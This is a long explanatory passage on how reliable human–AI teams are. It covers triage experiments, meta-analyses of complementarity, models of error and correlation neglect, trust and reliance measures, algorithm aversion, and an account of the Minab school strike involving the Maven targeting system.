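Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied triage during a simulated pandemic. Experienced ambulance nurses played a hospital doctor who had to send each patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients deteriorated while they waited, so a slow decision could also do harm. The nurses could see each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, profession and marital status. (Triage is also the subject of later experiments funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.)

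The nurses first did the task alone and then with agents that had different amounts of authority:

| Division of authority | What the agent did | What the nurse did |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Advised on each patient | Made every decision |
| Dynamic task allocation | Decided routine cases and passed on those it identified as moral | Decided the moral cases and could take over others |
| Supervised autonomy | Decided every case | Supervised, and could revise the agent's values after the task |

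For the second and third arrangements, a questionnaire asked each nurse whether to give priority to patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. The agent started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. It then added 0.25 for each priority the patient met and subtracted 0.25 for each one the patient didn't. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward.

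Suppose a nurse gave priority to medical workers, parents and people under 60. A 45-year-old doctor with children and average symptoms would score 2.75 and go to intensive care. A 70-year-old retired bus driver with severe symptoms and no children would score 2.25 and go to the ward. Few nurses who chose those priorities would expect that result, so an agent can follow a person's stated values and still make decisions the person would reject.

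If two patients had the same score and there was only one bed, the agent in the second arrangement left the choice to the nurse, while the autonomous agent gave the bed to whichever patient came first.

The nurses generally found the simulation believable. They felt in control of whether the team acted morally when the consequences of a decision appeared quickly, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agents' explanations during the task, although they said afterwards that the explanations were useful.

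Van der Waa and colleagues described their study as exploratory and gathered their evidence from interviews and from nurses thinking aloud. Everyone tried the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the differences between arrangements. The advice in the first arrangement came from 10 people who were not medical experts and who had sorted the patients without any shortage of beds, so a nurse who rejected it may have been right.

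The study is most useful for its approach to decisions with no agreed right answer, which the earlier experiments left out. Van der Waa and colleagues propose to assess whether people feel in control, whether the team follows the written ethical guidelines, and whether the people involved find its behaviour ethically appropriate. A nurse may feel fully in control of a team that breaks the guidelines, so a hospital should not treat a feeling of control as evidence of good decisions.

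### Surveys of experts

People with command experience can say what they would require of an artificial teammate before they have one. In a companion survey, McCarthy and colleagues asked 12 Sonalysts employees with military backgrounds what would make them trust an agent. Three mentioned understanding the logic of its decisions, and two mentioned a history of good performance. Two wanted it to signal when a problem was beyond its limits. Respondents also said that erratic or apparently wrong actions would damage their trust.

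They also rated possible features from 1 to 5. An agent's ability to notify teammates of progress and changes had the highest average, 4.67, followed by its ability to accept guidance as priorities change, at 4.50. Most disagreed that humans and agents should have interchangeable roles, and one objected to any decision about weapons without a human component.

The two most relevant answers, understanding and a good record, match the two sides of the argument over whether reliable collaboration requires interpretability. They differed by only one person in a group of 12, which is too little to settle that argument. These employees also had little or no experience with autonomous agents, so they were predicting how they would react to something unfamiliar.

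The researchers in the other survey were also divided. Two called explainability critical, two important, and two desirable but not required. Their answers also depended on the form of the question. When they described an ideal agent in their own words, some wanted it to resemble a human teammate. But when McCarthy and colleagues asked whether people must perceive the agent as cognitively similar to themselves, the average rating was a neutral 3.0, the lowest for any feature of the agent. Surveys like these are good for finding requirements a designer has overlooked, but they are poor evidence of which requirements make a team more reliable.

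### Analysing failures before anything is built

By the time a hospital can test an agent with its staff, changing the design may be expensive. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose looking for failures while the team exists only as a diagram. "Left shifting" means moving this work earlier in the project.

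One method for finding failures in human–AI teams has five steps. Analysts draw the activities of the human and the machine in parallel lanes, mark every point where one passes something to the other, and apply a general list of possible failures at each point. They then rewrite the relevant failures for the specific job and trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects. The general list covers the machine's output, which might be inaccurate, biased, unstable or overconfident, among other things, and the person, who might ignore the output or use it for something the designers never intended.

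Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A controller with a heavy and complex workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the analysts consider a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. They trace this problem back to possible causes, such as unusual data or a constantly changing sequence, and forward to its possible effects. The controller might stop paying attention to the system or, at the other extreme, follow its recommendations without understanding them. Possible remedies include a warning when conditions approach the system's design limits, better training, and monitoring for unusual patterns in how controllers accept recommendations.

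The same analysis of the triage agent might reveal, without an experiment, that a patient whose blood pressure hovers around a cut-off would switch repeatedly between "urgent" and "can wait". The designers could then require a sustained change before the label changes. But a diagram can't show how often clinicians would ignore a label that keeps switching, and analysts will miss failures they don't imagine. Larwood and colleagues offer no evidence yet that teams designed with the method fail less often.

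### What researchers measure

Studies of human–AI teams usually combine several of the following measures.

| What is measured | Common method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Compare the team's decision with a known answer | Morally loaded decisions may have no such answer |
| Time | Record the time to a decision, or to recovery after the agent fails | A fast decision may be a careless one |
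| Workload | Ask people to rate their effort, or give them a second task | Ratings differ between people |
| Awareness of the situation | Pause the simulation and ask what is happening | The pause interrupts the work |
| Trust | Give people a questionnaire | Answers may not match behaviour |
| Acceptance and override | Log when people follow or reject the agent | A person may agree with the agent by coincidence |

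The National Academies committee considered measures of workload and awareness well established, because researchers had validated them over many years of studying automation. It was less satisfied with measures of trust, explanation quality, and people's understanding of an agent. Researchers had produced many competing versions of each, and the committee called for research to establish which are valid and for agreement on a common set. One way to test understanding is to ask people to predict what the agent will do next, because a correct prediction is harder to fake than a claim to understand the agent.

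People can badly misjudge their own performance, so a study that relies only on self-reports can reach the wrong conclusion. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the evaluation group METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

Logs of behaviour also need careful reading, because clinicians with the same override rate can end up with very different numbers of errors. If the triage agent mislabels 100 of 1,000 patients and two clinicians each override 10% of its labels, one who overrides exactly the 100 wrong labels ends up with no errors, while one who overrides 100 correct labels ends up with 200.

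### Students, stakes and rare errors

Six of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed used only students or student pilots, and only one used certified air traffic controllers. A study of baggage screening used volunteers who did not work as screeners. It is uncertain whether using such participants affects the results. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but their comparison included only a dozen licensed nurses, too few to rule out a moderate difference between nurses and students.

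Imagined stakes could distort the results in either direction. A student who earns $9 an hour for spotting simulated aircraft has less reason to double-check an alert than a pilot with passengers. But the student also has no passengers, radio calls or tired colleagues to attend to, which may leave more time for checking. Similarly, a clinician may check the agent less with a full waiting room than in a quiet laboratory.

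Experiments also contain far more dangerous events and errors than ordinary work does. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, about half of the aircraft were on conflicting paths. The first alert they tested caught 78% of the conflicts and gave a false alarm for 29% of the other aircraft, so 36 of its 46 alarms were genuine. If only 1 aircraft in 100 were in conflict, fewer than 3% of the same alert's alarms would be genuine, and pilots would soon treat it very differently. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half the alarms in some real air traffic systems may be false.

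Rare errors are difficult to study. If an agent is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a participant who sees 80 cases will probably never see an error. Researchers therefore plant more errors, but participants who have just seen the agent fail several times are likely to be more watchful than people who haven't seen it fail for a month. Planted errors can show whether people are able to catch a mistake, but they give a poor estimate of how often people will catch one in ordinary work.

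Many of the aids in these studies were also much simpler than current agents. Unlike a cockpit alert that turns a border red, a current agent can request a blood test, answer questions or write a persuasive justification for a wrong label. People probably still follow bad advice sometimes, but thresholds and percentages from older experiments may not apply to current agents.

Even a realistic laboratory test can miss practical obstacles. The National Academies committee describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions. It proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of features of the clinics and their work that the developers discovered only in the field. The committee regards simulation as suitable for basic research but wants later tests to include real-world uncertainty. The triage agent would therefore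 need a supervised trial in the emergency department after any success in simulation.

### How teams change as people learn

Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots spent three hours on the experiment over two days, whereas a clinician might work with the same agent for years. An experiment this short can't show whether clinicians would learn which patients the agent misjudges or would gradually stop checking its work.

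A 2024 review of 74 studies found that human–AI teams did worse on average than the human or the AI working alone, whichever was better. Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues have since re-examined those studies to see whether participants had a chance to learn, according to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026). Participants were told the right answer after their decisions in only 10 of the 74 studies, and none compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't.

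Teams tended to outperform the better partner when people received both feedback and explanations from the AI. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse teamwork, and feedback without explanations made no clear difference. Perhaps people need to see the right answers before they can tell which explanations to trust. But the comparison is between studies with different tasks, so something else about the 10 studies might explain the result. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for language models.

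People can also learn how far to trust an agent by seeing it fail. *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) reports two experiments, each with more than 500 people, in which explanations and control over a recommendation system could lead people to trust it too much. Lower-quality recommendations countered this by leading them to use their own judgment. In a robot task with 119 people, lower reliability also helped some users adjust their trust, because they could recognise several mistakes. A hospital could let new staff practise on past cases that include its agent's real errors, without making the agent itself less reliable.

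Feedback is harder to provide in real work than in an experiment. A clinician may send a patient to the waiting room and finish the shift before anyone discovers that the patient is having a heart attack, so the hospital would have to deliberately report outcomes back to the clinician. Even then, the outcomes wouldn't show whether a decision involving moral judgment was fair.

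## When a team is more reliable than its members

Team reliability is how dependably a human and an agent together reach an acceptable final decision. For decisions with a right answer, researchers can measure it by the team's error rate, the share of final decisions that are wrong. A team achieves complementarity if it decides better than either the human or the agent alone. In the running example, the agent alone mislabels 100 of 1,000 patients and the clinician alone mislabels 120, so together they would have to mislabel fewer than 100.

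### The team's error rate

A patient gets the wrong label if the agent is wrong and the clinician accepts its label, or if the agent is right and the clinician overrides it. Let e be the agent's error rate, d the share of its errors that the clinician catches, and f the share of its correct labels that the clinician wrongly overrides. The first kind of error affects a share e(1 − d) of all patients and the second a share (1 − e)f, so:

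Team error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the clinician catches 60% of the agent's errors and overrides 5% of its correct labels. If the agent mislabels 100 of 1,000 patients, the clinician misses 40 of those errors and overrides 45 of the 900 correct labels. The team mislabels 85 patients, or 8.5%, which is a lower error rate than either member has alone.

Suppose the hospital buys an agent that errs in only 2% of cases. People tend to catch a smaller share of a good agent's errors, so we assume d falls to 30% while f stays at 5%. In 1,000 cases, the clinician catches 6 of the 20 errors and misses 14, but overrides 49 of the 980 correct labels. The team's error rate is 6.3%, which is about half the clinician's own rate and lower than the first team's, but more than three times the rate of the new agent alone.

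Review improves on the agent alone only if it removes more errors than it adds:

ed > (1 − e)f

Equivalently, d/f > (1 − e)/e. The clinician must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one with the first agent, and more than 49 times as likely with the second. The clinician's actual ratios are 12 and 6, so only the first team meets the condition. Even if the clinician caught all 20 of the second agent's mistakes, overriding 5% of its correct labels would add 49 new errors.

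A team can meet this condition and still fall short of complementarity. If the agent erred in 30% of cases and the clinician caught half of its errors, with f still at 5%, the team's error rate would be 18.5%. The clinician would do better alone, with an error rate of 12%.

A team with a very good agent can meet the condition by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose the second agent flags 50 patients it is unsure about, and these include 10 of its 20 errors. If the clinician reviews only those 50, with the same d and f, the review removes 3 errors and adds 2. The team then mislabels 19 patients instead of 63. This works only if the agent's discrimination is good.

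The formula assumes a choice between two labels, where overriding a wrong label always produces the right one. Many triage scales have more than two levels, so a clinician may spot an error and replace it with another error. The formula also counts all errors equally, but a hospital could reasonably prefer the second team to its agent alone if the 6 errors that the clinician catches involve heart attacks and the 49 wrong overrides only move people with minor injuries up the queue.

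### Shared blind spots

Multiplying the two members' error rates gives the rate at which both are wrong about the same patient only if the clinician is as accurate on the patients the agent gets wrong as on everyone else. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the clinician 12%, multiplying gives 1.2%. This calculation uses the clinician's general accuracy, 88%, in place of d in the formula.

The same patients are often difficult for both the clinician and the agent. A heart attack without chest pain can mislead both, and so can a record that lists the wrong medication. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, the agent mislabels 100 and the clinician would mislabel 120, and that 60 patients are in both groups. Both are then wrong about 6% of patients, five times the 1.2% expected if their errors were independent. The clinician and the agent don't disagree about those 60 patients, so nothing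 alerts anyone to the errors.

In general, the share of patients that both get wrong is:

eh + r√(e(1 − e)h(1 − h))

Here h is the human's error rate and r is the correlation between the two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Even a fairly weak correlation of 0.2 raises the figure in this example from 1.2% to 3.1%.

A hospital can measure how many errors clinicians and the agent share by asking clinicians to label a set of past patients without seeing the agent's labels, then counting the patients that both got wrong. The team may also make mistakes when only one of them is wrong, because whoever settles the disagreement may choose the wrong label.

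### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence can also mislead a clinician about how much support a conclusion has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already accounts for key test results, and so counts them twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect.

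Suppose a clinician initially puts the odds that a man with chest pain is having a heart attack at 1 to 1. A normal ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, halves the odds, and his grey skin triples them. The odds are now 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The agent recommends "can wait" because of the same ECG. If the clinician treats this recommendation as separate evidence and halves the odds again, they fall to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%.

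More evidence never makes decisions worse on average for someone who weighs all of it correctly. Amin and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails under correlation neglect, so an informative AI can make a person's decisions worse.

The same group developed the idea in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which MIT publicised on 30 November 2026. The paper models a person and an AI who each hold clues to a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust factor, β, and adds the result to their own evidence. Someone who neither discounts nor exaggerates the AI's evidence has a β of 1.

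If the person ignores the overlap completely, the AI can do harm only when λ is greater than 1 − β/2. This means the person must already have more than half of the AI's evidence if they trust it fully, or more than three-quarters if their trust factor is 0.5. Some distrust therefore protects people from a weak, redundant AI, but it also makes them waste evidence from a strong one.

The error rates below come from applying the model's formulas to the triage example, assuming full trust and equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent patients.

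| Share of the agent's evidence the clinician already has | Team error rate if the clinician ignores the overlap | Team error rate if the clinician allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 10.2% | 9.9% |

At 80% overlap, double-counting makes the team slightly worse than the agent alone, but it accounts for little of the rise in the error rate from 4.1%. A clinician who allows for the overlap perfectly still errs in 9.9% of cases, because the agent adds little new evidence. In this example, an agent with different evidence would help far more than a warning about double-counting. Kong and colleagues likewise recommend training AI to supply what people lack, even if this doesn't make the AI more accurate.

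MIT's press release, which WebWire published as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, overstates how badly a team can perform. According to the release, a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect will do worse than either member would alone. Under the paper's theorem, such a team can do worse than its better member but never worse than both.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw a response from one of two AI models and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI. Workers with the stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, which was not statistically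 distinguishable from the model's own score of 78.7%.

GPT-4o outperformed its team mainly because workers trusted it too little, giving the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. Double-counting doesn't explain the gap. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the results ruled out the hypothesis that workers ignored this overlap completely.

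When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up with its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92% of these cases and raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, a similar rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real workers, probably because the workers could read the model's reasoning, which the rule couldn't take into account.

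The double-counting result is therefore a theoretical warning that this dataset neither confirms nor rules out for other settings. Both AI models are now old, and quiz questions are a poor substitute for patients. Kong and colleagues caution against applying their estimates to medicine. A hospital could still collect the same information about its own team, since the method requires only the human's judgment with and without AI, the AI's judgment alone, and the right answer.

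### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes. It used Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. A positive g means the team did better. Berger and colleagues later re-examined this review for the effects of feedback.

Human–AI teams did clearly better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever member was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, AI helped people, but the teams did not achieve complementarity.

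The average combines opposite results. Teams did better than their stronger member when humans alone outperformed the AI, but worse when the AI was stronger. The average effect also varied by task. According to Ferrario, Facchini and Durán's summary of the review in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), it was negative for tasks that involve predicting a right answer and positive for creative tasks, such as producing images or text. Medical, military and legal decisions mostly resemble the prediction tasks.

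The error formula suggests that a stronger AI might be harder to improve on because it makes few errors for a partner to correct and gives many correct answers that a partner could wrongly change. In creative work, a person can edit a draft or combine two ideas, so the team can produce something neither partner would have produced alone.

The 2024 review mostly covered older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the figures, which gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

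| Comparison | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The studies in the two reviews hardly overlap, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to older AI. The newer review doesn't show that teams are getting worse, because its interval for the second comparison, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the old estimate, and the new estimate shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most could not have detected a team that was worse than its AI.

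The update also found that teams improved most over the human alone when the AI was the stronger member. The 2024 finding of losses in such cases came from comparing teams with the AI alone. The second triage team's 6.3% error rate fits both findings, since it is much lower than the clinician's 12% and much higher than the agent's 2%.

Teams did better on both comparisons when the human and the AI divided the work. For example, a triage agent might check each patient's drug list while the clinician examines the patient, instead of both judging the same record. This finding is exploratory, though, because the experiments with divided work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

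Both averages warrant caution. Results varied enormously between experiments, so an average is weak evidence about any particular team. The comparison with the better member is also slightly biased against teams in small experiments, because if the human, the AI and the team were all equally good, either the human or the AI would usually score higher than the team by chance. AI agents may also have misread some papers in the 2026 update. A second AI agent found no wrong figures, but it checked a sample of only 30 papers, and the researchers' own checks were similarly small. A hospital that wants to know whether its team achieves complementarity has to test the clinician, the agent and the team on the same cases.

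### Complementarity as a goal

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is a poor goal in itself. They define it as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given set of cases:

Team's error < the smaller of (human's error, AI's error)

Nobody can apply this test until the right answers are known, so it can't help a clinician decide whether to follow the agent on the patient in front of them. It also doesn't show whether the result will hold after a software update. A team can pass and still perform very badly, for instance if it errs in 40% of cases when each member alone would err in 45%. It can also pass on average but fail for a particular group of patients. The test doesn't measure the size of the improvement or the time and effort it takes. Ferrario and colleagues add that researchers still lack a good theory of how an exchange between a person and an AI produces the improvement.

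The two triage teams show that complementarity can be a misleading goal. The first team achieves it and mislabels 85 of 1,000 patients, while the second does not and mislabels 63. A hospital that aimed for complementarity would choose the first team, and would have to refuse the better agent to maintain complementarity.

As an alternative, Ferrario and colleagues ask when someone affected by the decision, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in accepting the team's conclusion. Their answer comes from reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Here, the process is the whole interaction between the human and the AI, including the rules for how they work together.

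A history of complementarity is one piece of evidence that the process is reliable, because it suggests that each member corrects some of the other's mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues also want evidence that the team's performance is stable and holds up for different groups, that the task and data meet the field's standards, and that the institution trains its staff, monitors errors and controls updates. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. It isn't necessary because no team could beat a perfect agent, yet a person who always followed that agent would still be part of a reliable process.

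This is a better way to judge the two triage teams, because the second team's lower error rate counts in its favour. However, Ferrario and colleagues give no fixed weights to the kinds of evidence, since they think the weights depend on the context. Two inspectors could therefore disagree about whether the same team is reliable enough. Much of the evidence about performance also still requires right answers, which a morally loaded decision may not have.

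### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 dead, 120 of them children.

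The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. US records still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. According to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

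The site entered the Maven Smart System with this old classification. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders plan strikes. The school became a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff at US Central Command relied on it too much. These staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

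Palantir's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. Another source said that after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one.

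An earlier account, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames people and points out that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The two accounts are compatible. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school on its own, and that the head of Central Command says humans make the final decisions.

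Investigators submitted the Pentagon's report in April, but the department had still not released it by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Accounts of what went wrong therefore rest largely on anonymous officials. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, although its report is not binding.

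If the officials' account is right, Minab is a severe case of a shared blind spot. Suppose three reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten. If their errors are independent, only one wrong target in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all rely on the same outdated record, they can all miss an error in it almost every time. Maven was not an independent check, because it worked from the same record. Staff who expected Maven to flag errors in that record may have checked less carefully themselves.

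A useful check would have needed a different source, such as a public map or a comparison of recent and old satellite images. The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, but it had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether such a review would have caught the mistake.

It is much harder to say whether AI made targeting less reliable. Outdated records were a problem long before Maven, and nobody has published error rates for strikes planned with and without it. Speed matters in either case, because US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and at that pace even a 1% error rate would mean about ten wrong targets in a day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false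 assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the greater risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't know whether its tools make things better or worse.

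## Trust, reliance and the human check

A hospital that has a clinician review its triage agent's labels expects the clinician to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. Whether the clinician does so depends on what they believe about the agent, but also on factors largely unrelated to belief, such as how many people are in the waiting room.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

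An agent is trustworthy to the extent that it does its job dependably. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is an act, such as accepting a label. In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust, and trust shapes what they intend to do, but other things can still prevent them from doing it. Reliance is appropriate if the person follows the agent when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

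Each of these can occur without the others. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See give this as a case of misplaced trust. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. An operator may also trust a system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

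People can also rely on an agent they don't trust. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. A clinician with forty people waiting might accept every label from an agent she considers mediocre, because she can't check them all. On a quiet night, she might check each label against the record and accept only those the record supports. Her reliance would then be appropriate, although she still wouldn't trust the agent.

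*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's advice, so differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in the agent will therefore learn fairly little about how they use it.

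Lee and See distinguish several ways trust can fail to match what a machine can do. Trust may be too high or too low. It may also respond too weakly to differences in capability, as when an update raises the agent's error rate from 2% to 20% and the clinician hardly notices. Or it may be too general, as when the clinician trusts the agent equally with broken wrists and with confused elderly patients, although the agent is good only with the wrists.

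Trust can also match an agent's quality by accident. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) follows earlier work in calling trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A clinician who trusts a good agent because its screen looks professional would also trust a bad agent with the same screen.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Max Schemmer, Niklas Kühl and colleagues proposed two ratios that are now standard. Both require the person to give an answer before seeing the agent's, and then make a final decision.

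Relative AI reliance = times the person switches to the agent's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the agent right

Relative self-reliance = times the person keeps their own right answer ÷ times the person was right and the agent wrong

Suppose a clinician and the triage agent disagree about 70 patients. The agent is right about 50 of them, and the clinician switches to the agent's answer in 35 of these cases, so relative AI reliance is 35/50, or 0.70. The clinician is right about the other 20 and keeps their own answer in 8 of them, so relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40.

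The clinician ends up right about 43 of the 70 patients, compared with 20 if they had ignored the agent and 50 if they had always followed it. The clinician's judgment therefore lost the team seven correct labels. With the same ratios but a weaker agent, the clinician could have done better to ignore it. If the agent had been right about 20 of the patients and the clinician about 50 without its help, the clinician would have ended up right about 34.

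The AI reliance and self-reliance ratios are informative only together, because someone who always follows the agent scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The ratios also leave out every case in which the clinician and the agent made the same mistake, and calculating them requires knowing the right answers.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) applied this approach to 46 physicians, who gave 736 answers to clinical questions both with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When a physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched 64.3% of the time.

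Adding a supporting citation to the model's advice made the physicians more willing to accept it, whether or not it was correct. Relative AI reliance rose from 34% to 77%, but relative self-reliance fell from 92% to 35%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off for explanations that included examples. For reliance to become more appropriate, people need something that helps them tell good advice from bad, not just more convincing advice.

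### Why people abandon a good algorithm

Under-reliance is the failure to follow an agent that is right. In *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies with 2,367 participants, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that one cause is that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes.

In the first study, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done, using eight facts from each student's application. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 practice forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own later forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Other studies had participants rank US states by number of airline passengers instead, or choose between the model and another person.

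Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the student task and 90–97% more on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform the human, and even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its results. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing a human err lowered confidence in the human in only one.

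Dietvorst and colleagues had obtained weaker results in some similar earlier studies, so they repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found the effect again. It also held among participants who had seen the model win, for whom the difference had not been statistically significant in the smaller version of the study.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In six experiments, laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who hadn't seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in the human. People may start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it after a few visible mistakes. Hospital staff could therefore rely too much on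 an agent in the first week and too little after its first obvious error.

Mistakes on tasks that look easy probably damage trust the most. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier findings that people judge a system less accurate if it fails on an "easy" task than on a hard one. This is a problem for agents built on language models, which can interpret a complicated record correctly and then get a patient's age wrong.

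Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that part of people's aversion to algorithms that err comes from assuming that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the aversion. A hospital should do this only if its algorithm can learn, since many agents repeat the same mistake until somebody updates them. Dietvorst and colleagues found in their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people will also use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

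Choosing one forecaster for a whole series of bets is quite different from reviewing an agent's advice case by case. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied case-by-case review in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On the questions they discussed as a team, the players gave an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates and then made a final choice. Together, the players and AI did better than either did alone. The players failed to benefit from a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%.

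However, when one AI teammate agreed with the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the other teammate's right answer 64.5% of the time. If a hospital adds a second agent as a safeguard, that agent may therefore sometimes give clinicians an excuse to keep a wrong label.

### Automation bias and rare failures

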